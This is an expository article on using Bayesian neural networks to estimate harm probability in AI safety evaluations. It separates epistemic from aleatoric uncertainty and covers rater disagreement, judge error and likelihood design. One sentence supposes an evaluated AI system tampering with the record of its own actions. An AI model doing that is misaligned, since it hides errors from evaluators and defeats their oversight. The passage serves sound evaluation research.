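# Bayesian neural networks for estimating harm risk and separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in safety evaluations

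## Harm probability and its two kinds of uncertainty

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, instead of one fixed value for each weight. Its predictions therefore have a spread, and a wide spread is a sign that the network has too little data. In the safety testing of AI systems, such a network can estimate how likely a system is to do harm on a given input and how reliable that estimate is.

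A safety evaluation measures how often an AI system produces harmful outputs or actions on a set of inputs that testers choose. The testers run the system (the *evaluated system*) on each input, and a *judge*, which is a person or another model, labels each result harmful or harmless. A harmful result is a *harm event*, written H = 1. If 30 of 1,000 prompts end in a harm event, the measured rate is 3%. This rate is an average over the chosen prompts, so it could come from a system with a 3% risk on every prompt or from one that is safe on nearly all prompts but almost certain to do harm on a small cluster of them.

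To estimate the probability of harm for a single input, the testers can train a second network on the labelled results. This *harm model* takes an input and returns an estimate of its *harm probability*, p, the probability that H = 1 for that input. It is separate from the evaluated system and does not answer prompts. It also has a different purpose from a *guard model*, a classifier that screens prompts or outputs for harm while a system is in use, although the two may share a design.

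### From a prompt to a probability

A network works on numbers, so the first step turns the text of the prompt into a long list of them. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies some simple non-linear rule to the sums, such as replacing every negative value with zero. The last layer yields a single number, the score s, which may be anything from very negative to very positive. The logistic function then squeezes the score into the range between 0 and 1:

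$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

A score of 0 gives a harm probability of 0.5, a score of 3.9 gives 0.98 and a score of −3.9 gives 0.02. Many classifiers produce one score per class and use the *softmax* function, which exponentiates each score and divides each result by their sum. With only two classes, harmful and harmless, the softmax probability of harm equals the logistic function of the harmful score minus the harmless score.

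Training adjusts the weights until the predicted probabilities fit the judge's labels. These probabilities should also match observed frequencies, so that about one in five of all prompts that receive 0.2 end in a harm event. This agreement is called *calibration*. It has to be tested empirically, because a network can fit its training labels closely and still be poorly calibrated.

### Bayes' rule over the weights

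Ordinary training ends with one set of weights. Many other sets would have fitted the labels about as well, and they may give quite different answers on inputs unlike those in the training data. The Bayesian approach keeps all of them and gives each a plausibility, using Bayes' rule:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

Here w is a complete set of weights and D is the labelled data. The *prior*, p(w), is how plausible the weights are before seeing any labels; a common choice is a bell curve centred on zero for every weight. The *likelihood*, p(D | w), is the probability that a network with those weights assigns to the labels the judge gave. The denominator averages the likelihood over all possible weights, so that the probabilities add up to one. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability distribution over the weights after seeing the data.

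Charnock, Perreault-Levasseur and Lanusse (2020), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, illustrate the reasoning with ten dice that show nine ones and a six. With fair dice, the chance of that result is about 0.000017%. If every die has a 90% chance of landing on one and a 10% chance of landing on six, the chance is about 38%. If nine of the dice always land on one and the tenth always lands on six, the result is certain. Likelihood alone thus favours the most contrived explanation, and only the prior counts against it. Someone who considers just the fair dice and the 90/10 loading, and who thought the loading a million times less plausible before the roll, should still put about 70% on the loading afterwards.

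Nobody can calculate the denominator exactly for a network of any substantial size, so practical methods approximate the posterior and work with samples. A *posterior sample* is one set of weights drawn from the posterior or its approximation, or one member of an ensemble of separately trained networks. The testers run the prompt through each posterior sample and average the resulting harm probabilities to get the *posterior predictive harm probability*.

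### Two prompts with the same 0.5

Suppose two prompts both get a posterior predictive harm probability of 0.5. For one of them, every posterior sample gives 0.5. For the other, half the posterior samples give 0.02 and half give 0.98.

The prompt on which all the samples agree might be similar to prompts with hundreds of runs in the training data. In about half of those runs, the evaluated system complied and did harm, and in the rest it refused. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to either outcome. Any weights that fit those labels must give the prompt a harm probability close to 0.5.

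The prompt on which the samples disagree might be unfamiliar, such as a request written in a cipher that appears nowhere in the training data. Some of the weight sets that fit the labels give this request the same low score as gibberish, which never led to harm. Others give it the same high score as the plain-language request it encodes, which nearly always did. The labels collected so far are consistent with both scores.

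Now the testers run each prompt once more, and both outputs are harmful. On the unfamiliar prompt, half the posterior samples had put the probability of harm at 0.98 and half at 0.02, so Bayes' rule shifts the weights of the two groups from 50:50 to 98:2. The new average is 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02, or about 0.96. A harmless output would have lowered it to about 0.04. On the familiar prompt, every posterior sample assigned the same probability to a harmful output, so the new label leaves their weights unchanged. The probability of harm on the next run is still 0.5, and it would stay there after a thousand more labels.

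*Aleatoric uncertainty* is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if we knew the true harm probability. *Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty about the harm probability itself, which more data or a better model could reduce. On the familiar prompt, all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. On the unfamiliar prompt, nearly all of it is epistemic, but the less likely outcome would still have a 2% chance after the testers had settled how the evaluated system handles the cipher. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by comparing whether a tossed coin will land on heads or tails with whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who doesn't know Swahili might give even odds on both questions, but could resolve only the second by checking a dictionary.

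One softmax score is not enough to distinguish the two prompts. If the score is the average over posterior samples, it is 0.5 in both cases, and the spread is lost. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a coin, for which the predicted probability of heads is one half whether its bias is completely unknown or it is known for certain to be fair. A score from a single trained network can mislead even more. On the unfamiliar prompt it would be near 0.02 or near 0.98, depending on which weights the training run reached, and it would not show that another run could have produced the opposite. Their survey's example of misplaced confidence is an image classifier that assigned probabilities of 83% and 88% to wrong labels for two photographs.

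The source of the uncertainty matters because testers can usually postpone a decision or pay for another label, which would be very useful on one prompt and useless on the other. It would be irrelevant only if their sole option were to bet on the next output, since they should then offer the same odds on both prompts. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesians often use this kind of betting argument to claim that the source is irrelevant.

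### Where the distinction comes from

Researchers in this field worked out the mathematics before they adopted the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric". In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, MacKay (1992) derived error bars for a network's weights and outputs. In *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks*, published the same year, he argued that a classifier's output should be averaged over the posterior. This averaging "moderates" the output of the most probable network by moving it away from 0 and 1, and it improved performance in his tests.

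MacKay had approximated the posterior with a bell curve. Neal (1992), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics*, drew sets of weights from the posterior by simulating a random process that visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability. His 1995 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, reported good results for large networks on small data sets, given suitable priors. This is encouraging for harm models, since labels from human judges are expensive.

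The words *aleatoric* ("relating to chance") and *epistemic* ("relating to knowledge") have a long history in the study of probability. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) find them in machine-learning papers from 2012 and 2014 and date their popularity to work by Yarin Gal and his co-authors in 2016 and 2017. In the best known of these papers, *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) built a network that estimates both kinds of uncertainty at every pixel of a street scene. Aleatoric uncertainty was high along the edges of objects and far from the camera. Epistemic uncertainty was high on pixels that were hard to interpret, including a footpath that the network failed to pick out. Kendall and Gal argued that modelling aleatoric uncertainty matters more when data is abundant,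 because the data removes most epistemic uncertainty, but that aleatoric uncertainty alone can't be used to detect inputs unlike the training data. This limitation matters for estimating harm because labels may be abundant for everyday requests but don't exist for a newly invented attack.

In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in two ways, one using entropy and the other variance, and tested whether the separation helps in choosing new data. Over 150 rounds, they selected data points by either epistemic or total uncertainty. Selecting by epistemic uncertainty produced clearly better predictions on two of three toy problems and about equally good ones on the third. It helped where noise varied across the inputs, because selecting by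 total uncertainty kept favouring noisy regions where there was little left to learn.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman reviewed this literature and added a distinction that harm models need. Part of epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to find the best weights, and the rest comes from the possibility that even the best network of the chosen type is wrong. A posterior over weights covers only the first part, because it assumes the type of network is right. This omission may be small for a very flexible network. A more serious problem is *distribution shift*, when a harm model's inputs differ from those in its training data. It is like swapping the coin between tosses, so that past tosses no longer bound its bias.

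### The same doubt under another description

Whether uncertainty counts as epistemic or aleatoric depends on the model and its inputs. If half the runs of the familiar prompt used one set of operator instructions and half used another, the evaluated system might always comply under the first and always refuse under the second. A harm model that receives only the prompt can then do no better than a harm probability of 0.5. With the instructions added to its input, the probability becomes 1 or 0. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show more generally that an extra feature can separate two overlapping classes, which lowers aleatoric uncertainty, but the richer input requires more data, so epistemic uncertainty rises. In the extreme case, a harm model that received the evaluated system's random seed would face almost no aleatoric uncertainty, but no realistic number of labels would be enough to train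 it.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty "a modeling convention" rather than a property of the data. In a safety evaluation, the claim that "the remaining risk is irreducible" is therefore incomplete unless the testers state which inputs the harm model had.

Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty means. The unfamiliar prompt is close to a case that ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* discusses, in which only two candidate probabilities remain plausible, 0 and 1. The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is *mutual information*, the expected fall in uncertainty about the outcome from learning the weights. By this measure, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum because the two candidates disagree completely. A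 rival school counts the plausible candidates, and puts epistemic uncertainty near its minimum because only two remain. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, discusses the same example and concludes that there is no universal agreement on the concept. Mutual information seems more useful for testers deciding what to label next, since one label would show which candidate is right.

Bickford Smith and colleagues object that researchers use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. "Aleatoric" has referred to the noise in the training data, the noise in the data used to check a model, and the average uncertainty of the posterior samples, which can all differ. Mutual information is only an estimate, sometimes a very poor one, of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. They would start from the decision at hand and the loss from getting it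 wrong, and define uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects from their own best choice. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) makes the same objection and builds a comparison with the outside world into the definition of risk. The blog post makes the milder recommendation of keeping both terms but stating each time exactly which quantity they refer to.

More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which all the training data come from one region, the question concerns another, and nothing observed in the first bears on the second. No amount of further data from the first region reduces the epistemic uncertainty, while a single observation from the second removes it. Young therefore separates epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce from epistemic uncertainty that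 only data from elsewhere can reduce. The extra label on the cipher prompt was so informative because the testers ran that exact prompt. By Young's calculation, labelling 10,000 random prompts from a usage log with one cipher request in every 100,000 would have barely reduced their epistemic uncertainty about the cipher prompt.

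## Defining the harm event and collecting labels

Before collecting labels, testers have to decide exactly which event counts as H = 1, and their choice determines how much of the uncertainty is aleatoric. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) discusses a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure.

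The uncertainty about a reply depends on how the harm event is defined. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe and eight answered "unsure". If the harm event is that a randomly chosen rater calls the reply unsafe, its probability is 61/104, or about 0.59, and collecting more votes would not make the next one easier to predict. If the event is that more than half of these raters call the reply unsafe, it has already happened and no uncertainty remains. Variance, p(1 − p), is a common measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome, and it is 0.24 for the first event and 0 for the second. The "unsure" votes also need a rule, since counting them as harmful would raise 0.59 to 0.66.

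Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the *DICES Dataset* to record disagreement about safety. In its more intensively rated part, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. The team discarded 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most projects. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". A trust-and-safety expert also labelled every conversation and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. Only the expert saw a problem in 30% of the conversations, and only the crowd did in 4%. Switching from the crowd's labels to the expert's would therefore change about a third of them, and testers can't use a statistical method to decide which definition of harm they should want.

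Small rules inside the definition also affect the labels. DICES raters answer 16 questions about each conversation, and a "yes" to any of them makes the rating unsafe. If raters ticked "yes" by accident on 2% of questions, independently each time, they would rate 28% of harmless conversations unsafe. The wording of the questions also affects how much raters differ. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of human reviewers scoring an AI agent, found that some reviewers were consistently stricter than others on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but that there was almost no such difference on questions about events, such as whether the video froze. "The output names a working dose" should therefore give more consistent labels than "the output is dangerously detailed", but labels based on a list of events will miss any danger the list leaves out.

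### Sampling, raters and missing context

Even with a fixed definition of the harm event, labels for the same prompt vary because the evaluated system's output is partly random, raters disagree about the same output, and the prompt leaves out context that affects the result.

A prompt with invented numbers shows how these combine. In half of its runs the operator's instructions permit the topic, and the evaluated system complies 80% of the time. In the other half the instructions forbid it, and the system always refuses. Three quarters of the raters call every compliant answer harmful, the remaining quarter call none of them harmful, and everyone accepts a refusal. The harm probability given the prompt alone is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.3, with a variance of 0.21. Each further input lowers the average variance that remains:

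| Inputs to the harm model | Remaining aleatoric variance |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.21 |
| Prompt and operator's instructions | 0.12 |
| Prompt, instructions and rater's identity | 0.06 |
| Prompt, instructions, rater's identity and output | 0 |

When the model receives the instructions as an input, the harm probability is 0.6 in half of the runs and 0 in the other half. The variances are 0.24 and 0, which average 0.12. The other 0.09 is now explained variation, because the model can predict the difference between the two harm probabilities. Once the model also receives the rater's identity, the only remaining uncertainty is whether the system will comply when the instructions permit it and a strict rater is judging.

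The size of each step depends on the order, since adding the rater's identity first would lower the variance only from 0.21 to 0.18. The last step also changes what the harm model predicts. A model that receives the output predicts how a rater will judge a given text, so testers who want to know how often the evaluated system produces text that raters judge harmful have to leave the output out.

Missing context is the hardest of these sources to notice, because nobody recorded it. A question about the lethal dose of a medicine may come from a nurse or from someone in crisis, and a rater who sees only the question has to guess which. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, propose asking a language model to list the possible clarifications of a request, merging those that mean the same thing, and measuring the spread of the remaining interpretations. They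 argue against measuring ambiguity by how much the model's answers vary. A model that lacks knowledge may give the same guess under every interpretation, which hides the ambiguity, or may answer two paraphrases differently, which makes a request look ambiguous when it isn't.

Their method scored 63.3 on three benchmarks at telling ambiguous from unambiguous inputs, compared with 60.9 for methods that use answers. On this scale, guessing scores 50 and a perfect method scores 100. Their method is good enough to suggest context that testers might add, but too weak to measure how much context is missing.

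### How much the rater's identity explains

In some evaluations, most of the disagreement between raters is predictable. The 2026 study *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* had three experts rate an AI system's answers on mental health and found that their ratings differed in a consistent direction. One expert rated the handling of boundaries 4 in 170 answers, and another rated it 2 in 163 of those. A harm model that isn't given the raters' identities would treat such a gap as random, although it is nearly constant.

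The effect was smaller but still large in *Reliability of AI Agents*. Differences between fortnightly batches, which include every change in the agent's behaviour over time, explained 1.4% of the variance in scores. Adding the identity of the reviewer raised this to 16.2%.

The simplest way to include raters is a multilevel model, which Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, fitted to eight safety datasets:

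$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here β₀ is the average rating, uᵢ is the strictness of rater i, vⱼ is the severity of item j, and εᵢⱼ is the remaining variation. For yes-or-no labels, the logistic function turns the sum of the first three terms into a probability. A single strictness number per rater may be too crude, because a reviewer of the AI agent could be strict on graded questions but lenient on the flag for unacceptable behaviour.

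Demographic groups are a poor substitute for individual raters. When Saakyan and colleagues added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity to the model, the variance between raters fell by only 5.25% on average. Adding the rater's cultural region instead lowered it by 5.08%. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) also found only a weak link between ratings and demographics in DICES, where rater agreement was low, with a coefficient of 0.24 where 1 is perfect.

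A large difference between groups can still leave most of the disagreement among raters unexplained. In the lynching conversation, 36% of the 25 White raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters called the reply unsafe, but race accounts for only about 11% of the variance in these raters' verdicts. Finer groups may be more cohesive. For DIVE, a dataset of safety ratings for generated images, *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports the ratio of agreement within each group to the group's agreement with everyone else. The ratio was 1.03 for Generation Z raters as a whole and 1.38 for Black Generation Z raters.

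A small average effect can also hide a large one on particular items. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that roughly 10% of the items in their datasets would be labelled "safe" by a process that ignores culture, even though some cultural group considers them unsafe. Testers can train the harm model with rater identities and then average its predictions over the people whose judgement the evaluation is meant to represent, and choosing those people is part of defining harm.

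None of this separates sincere opinions from careless labels. Aroyo and colleagues list this as a limitation of DICES, even though they removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Asking raters to label the same output again some weeks later would help, because a careless label is less likely to recur than a sincere one.

### Why one label per input is not enough

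Suppose testers run 100 different prompts once each and 50 end in a harm event. This result is consistent with every prompt having a harm probability of 0.5, in which case all the uncertainty is aleatoric. It is also consistent with half the prompts always leading to harm and the other half never doing so, in which case a better model could predict every label. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) point out in *Experts Don't Cheat* that a perfectly calibrated model may predict 0.5 for every prompt in either case.

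A Bayesian neural network trained on single labels can still separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, but the split depends on its assumptions about which inputs are similar. The network attributes the mixed labels on the 100 prompts to chance if it models the prompts as near-copies of one another, and to lack of knowledge if it models them as unrelated. These assumptions come from the prior and the network's design, and single labels are not enough to test them.

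Running each prompt twice makes it possible to separate aleatoric variance from differences between prompts. If every prompt has a harm probability of 0.5, about half of the pairs will be mixed, with one harmful and one harmless label, whereas none will be mixed if each prompt always gives the same result. The expected share of mixed pairs is twice the average of p(1 − p), so half the observed share estimates the average aleatoric variance without any assumption about similarity between prompts. With 18 mixed pairs among the 100 prompts, the estimate is 0.09. The variance of all the labels together is 0.25, so the remaining 0.16 comes from differences between prompts, which a good enough harm model could learn.

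Repeated labels can also be used to check a trained network's uncertainty estimates. Ghandeharioun, Eoff and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Sources of Uncertainty to Proxy Calibration*, trained an approximate Bayesian network to recognise emotions in photographs of faces, each labelled by at least ten people. The network's aleatoric uncertainty had a correlation of 0.30 with the raters' disagreement, and its epistemic uncertainty had almost none (−0.03). The aleatoric correlation is in the expected direction but accounts for only 9% of the variation in disagreement.

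### Predicting pairs of labels

Mixed pairs measure the aleatoric variance of a whole set of prompts. To get an estimate for each prompt, Johnson and colleagues train a network to predict both labels of a pair, with the first label given as input when it predicts the second. If the network has already learned the true probability, the first label doesn't change its prediction of the second, so the size of the change measures the network's epistemic uncertainty.

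For harm labels H₁ and H₂ from the same prompt, the epistemic variance is

$$V = P(H_1=1)\,\big[P(H_2=1 \mid H_1=1) - P(H_1=1)\big]$$

Multiplying out the bracket gives the probability that both labels are harmful minus the square of the probability that any one label is. Since the two labels are independent given the true harm probability p, this equals the average of p² minus the square of the average of p, which is the variance of p.

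A harmful first label leaves the prediction at 0.5 on the familiar prompt, so V = 0. On the cipher prompt, it raises the prediction from 0.5 to 0.96, so V = 0.5 × (0.96 − 0.5) = 0.23. The total variance is 0.25 on both prompts, and subtracting V gives an aleatoric variance of 0.25 on the familiar prompt and 0.02 on the cipher prompt.

Johnson and colleagues prove that if the network's predictions of pairs are calibrated, V equals the average squared gap between its predicted probability and the true one, over inputs the network does not distinguish. They tested this on small photographs, each of which more than 50 people had sorted into one of ten classes. The networks had to predict the share of people choosing each class. An ensemble of eight networks had an epistemic variance of 0.014, while its actual squared error was 0.053. Their best pair network had a variance of 0.054 and an error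 of 0.052. When they scrambled the centre of the images and added classes, the ensemble's error rose to 0.148 but its variance stayed at 0.014. The pair network's variance was 0.153 and its error was 0.150.

The result is a serious warning against treating an ensemble's disagreement as all of its epistemic uncertainty. The eight networks agreed closely because they had all failed to learn the same things. But the pair method sometimes produced negative variances, which are impossible for a calibrated model, and the team had to add a penalty to discourage them.

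Paired labels are useful even to testers who prefer a Bayesian network. For each prompt in a held-out set, they can subtract the predicted harm probability from both labels and multiply the two differences. The chance variation in the labels cancels on average, so the mean product estimates the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Johnson and colleagues use these products to rescale any model's epistemic variance and derive intervals from it. With a rescaled variance of 0.0005, for example, the interval is the predicted probability plus or minus √(0.0005/0.05), or 0.1. Such intervals contain the true harm probability for at least 95% of prompts if new prompts come from the same source as the held-out ones, but this may not hold under distribution shift.

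The two labels must also be independent given the harm model's input. Suppose that testers save money by having two raters judge the same output for the invented prompt, which has a harm probability of 0.3. If the first rater judges the output harmful, the evaluated system must have complied, so the probability that the second rater also judges it harmful rises to 0.75. The formula then gives an epistemic variance of 0.3 × (0.75 − 0.3) = 0.135, although the harm probability is known exactly. To avoid this, testers need a new run and a new rater for each label, and new operator instructions if the harm model doesn't see them.

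### Sixteen continuations per prefix

Some projects collect many more than two labels per input. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to estimate, from the first few words of an answer, the probability that the complete answer will be unsafe. They stopped a language model after 5 to 15 tokens (words or parts of words) and had it continue from that point 16 times, with up to 512 tokens each time. An automatic judge labelled each continuation safe or unsafe, and the fraction labelled unsafe became the target probability for that opening, or *prefix*. For example, four unsafe continuations gave a target of 0.25.

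ProbGuard receives the prompt and, for each step of the prefix, the 50 most likely tokens with their probabilities. It can therefore detect that the model nearly began with a refusal, even if the model's first word was "Sure". Training then moves ProbGuard's output towards the target.

Huang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on three language models and three sets of 1,000 prompts, using ten-token prefixes. They measured calibration by the Brier score, here the average squared difference between prediction and target, and by the expected calibration error, which groups similar predictions and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the mean target in each group. For Qwen3-8B on one of the prompt sets, ProbGuard had a Brier score of 0.014 and a calibration error of 0.025, compared with 0.115 and 0.098 for the best of 13 alternatives. It had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations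 of model and prompt set, and the lowest calibration error in eight.

The comparison favours ProbGuard because it was the only system trained on targets from this sampling procedure and this judge. Most of the other systems classify text as safe or unsafe, which is a different task from forecasting how an answer will end. The results also measure agreement with the judge's average verdict, so they cannot show whether people would find 25% of the continuations harmful when ProbGuard predicts 0.25.

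Sixteen draws leave considerable sampling error in each target. For n independent draws, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With p = 0.5 and n = 16, the standard error is 0.125, so a target of 0.5 could easily come from a true probability of 0.4 or 0.6. The relative error is larger for rare harms. If 1% of continuations are unsafe, all 16 will be safe with probability 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%, and the target will be exactly zero. If just one is unsafe, the target will be 0.0625, more than six times the true probability. Testers would need 299 draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe continuation.

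Huang and colleagues compared smaller samples with a reference of 128 draws per prefix. With 16 draws, the typical error was 0.071, and 3.6% of the safe-or-unsafe decisions changed. With 64 draws, these figures fell to 0.025 and 0.8%. The error at 16 draws is smaller than 0.125, the standard error for a probability of 0.5, as one would expect if many prefixes had a probability near 0 or 1. The square of 0.071 is about 0.005, so noise in the targets could account for about a third of the 0.014 Brier score.

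Noise in individual targets degrades the trained model less than these figures suggest. The draws are right on average, so a network can learn a risk of 1% from thousands of prefixes with 16 draws each if it treats the prefixes as alike. This again relies on the assumption about similar inputs. How to divide a fixed budget between new prompts and repeated draws depends on what the testers want to estimate.

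ProbGuard outputs a single probability, with no measure of epistemic uncertainty. A Bayesian harm model could use the same 16 verdicts as data and report both a prediction and the spread around it.

### Errors that every label shares

Collecting more labels reduces random error but does not correct a judge that is wrong in the same way each time. On one of the prompt sets, ProbGuard's judge caught 94.4% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless ones. If 2% of answers are harmful, such a judge will flag about 7.6% of all answers (0.02 × 0.944 + 0.98 × 0.058). As labels accumulate, every posterior sample converges to 7.6%, so the epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero. The aleatoric uncertainty is that of an event with a probability of 7.6%. Neither includes the error of 5.6 percentage points. An evaluated system that tampered with the record of its own actions would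 cause the same kind of hidden error.

The judge's error rates also depend on the definition of harm. Huang and colleagues measured them against the labels that came with the prompt set. GPT-5 flagged 41% of the answers that counted as harmless under those labels, but some of these flags may reflect a stricter definition of harm than the one behind the labels.

Using several judges exposes part of the problem. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models judge 141 answers from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated safety rate, and the judges' disagreements over particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Averaging over more judges reduces the variance due to the choice of judge, but adding test items does not. With three judges and three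 wordings of the judging instructions, the standard error would fall by 49%, at nine times the cost. Averaging cannot remove a mistake that all the judges share, and Messing notes that finding out which judge is correct requires labels from outside the panel. Because a new version of a judge model can behave differently from the old one, *Reliability of AI Agents* recommends treating each version as a separate rater.

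A small set of better labels, for instance from experts who follow the written definition closely, makes the error measurable. If s is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f the share of harmless ones that it flags, the testers can recover the true rate from the judged rate:

$$p = \frac{\text{judged rate} - f}{s - f}$$

In the example, (0.076 − 0.058) / (0.944 − 0.058) recovers the original 2%. The correction depends on accurate estimates of s and f. If the testers estimate f from 200 harmless answers, its standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, which alone gives the corrected harm rate of 2% a standard error of about 1.8 points. The correction turns the bias into epistemic uncertainty, which the testers can report and reduce with more expert labels.

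Many judges give a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. *Embracing Ambiguity* (Long, 2026) proposes having a cheap judge score every output, collecting better labels for a small sample, and fitting a curve that converts scores into harm probabilities. The curve can be a logistic function, which needs little data, or an *isotonic regression*, which can take any shape as long as the probability never falls as the score rises. If experts find harm in 30% of the outputs that the judge scored near 0.6, the curve maps 0.6 to 0.3. Long allows the better labels to come from a second language model, but then any bias in that model carries over into the curve.

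A rising curve rescales the judge's scores without changing their order. A judge that cannot decode a cipher may give a harmful encoded answer the same low score as a harmless one, and the curve will then assign both the same low probability. To correct this, experts have to decode and label some of the encoded answers, and the testers have to either fit a separate curve for encoded answers or give the harm model an input that marks the cipher.

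## Specifying the network, the prior and the likelihood

With labels in hand, testers can write down the harm model. An existing language model can supply most of its input, x, by converting the prompt into a few hundred or a few thousand numerical features, and the testers append whatever else they recorded, such as the operator's instructions or a marker for encoded text. The network turns x into a score, and the logistic function turns the score into a harm probability:

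$$s = f_w(x), \qquad p_w(x) = \mathrm{logistic}(s)$$

In the simplest network, the score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant called the *bias*. Deeper networks compute new features in their earlier layers and take the weighted sum of those features in the last layer.

A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a *Bernoulli* distribution. If the labels are independent given the inputs, the likelihood of n labels is the product of their separate probabilities:

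$$p(D \mid w) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_w(x_i)^{H_i}\,\big[1-p_w(x_i)\big]^{1-H_i}$$

Weights that give harm probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6 for three outputs labelled harmful, harmless and harmful have a likelihood of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.43.

If the prior is the usual zero-centred bell curve, with variance σ² for every weight, the negative logarithm of the posterior is

$$-\log p(w \mid D) = -\log p(D \mid w) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j w_j^2 + \text{constant}$$

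Ordinary training with *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, minimises this same expression and keeps only the weights at the minimum. The Bayesian model keeps the whole distribution. Its posterior predictive harm probability is an integral over all the weights, which the average over K posterior samples approximates:

$$P(H=1 \mid x, D) = \int p_w(x)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{w_k}(x)$$

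### Repeated runs, severity ratings and noisy scores

When testers run a prompt n times and k runs end in a harm event, the *binomial* likelihood uses the count directly:

$$P(k \mid p) = \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

One harmful run in four is 1.7 times as likely if the harm probability is 0.25 than if it is 0.5, while four in sixteen is 8.1 times as likely. A model trained only on the fraction, which is 25% in both cases, cannot distinguish them.

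The binomial likelihood assumes that runs are independent. If all sixteen runs use one set of operator instructions that isn't an input to the harm model, their results tend to agree. With a correlation of 0.2 between runs, sixteen runs carry as much information as 16/(1 + 15 × 0.2) = 4 independent runs. A *beta-binomial* likelihood allows for this correlation by letting the harm probability vary from batch to batch.

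For severity ratings, an *ordinal* likelihood keeps the single score and adds a cut-point c between each level and the next:

$$P(\text{severity} \le k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(c_k - s)}}$$

With four levels (harmless, minor, serious and severe) and cut-points at 0, 2 and 4, a score of 1 gives the levels probabilities of 0.27, 0.46, 0.22 and 0.05, so the probability of a serious or severe output is 0.27. Testers can later move the threshold for a harm event without retraining, and the many minor cases help to estimate the few severe ones. The drawback is that a change in the score shifts the odds at every cut-point by the same factor. If the evaluated system refuses a prompt half the time and produces something severe the other half, no single score fits both outcomes, because the refusals need a score of 0 and the severe outputs a score of 4.

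Kendall and Gal add a learned noise term to the score. The network has two outputs, a mean score f and a noise level τ:

$$s = f_w(x) + \tau_w(x)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,1)$$

The probability of a label is an average over ε. This average has no known exact formula, but random draws of ε approximate it with little extra computation, because only the last step has to be repeated. The noise reduces the influence of labels that the network cannot fit. With a mean score of 2, a harmless label adds 2.1 to the training loss (the negative log of the label's probability) without noise, but only 1.3 at a noise level of 3. The same noise raises the loss from a harmful label from 0.13 to 0.33, which discourages high noise levels where the labels are clean. Kendall and Gal report gains of 1–3% on image tasks from modelling noise in this way.

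With yes-or-no labels, however, the noise level cannot be estimated separately from the mean score. A mean score of 2 with a noise level of 3 gives a harm probability of 0.72, and so does a score of 0.93 with no noise, so the two cases cannot be distinguished with any number of independent labels. The noise level can be measured only if several runs share one draw of ε, and it then serves the same purpose as the beta-binomial.

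### What the prior implies about harm rates

Testers have expectations about harm rates but not about individual weights, so they use a *prior predictive check* to see what harm rates a prior over weights implies. Before using any labels, they draw weights from the prior, run prompts through the network with those weights, and look at the resulting harm probabilities.

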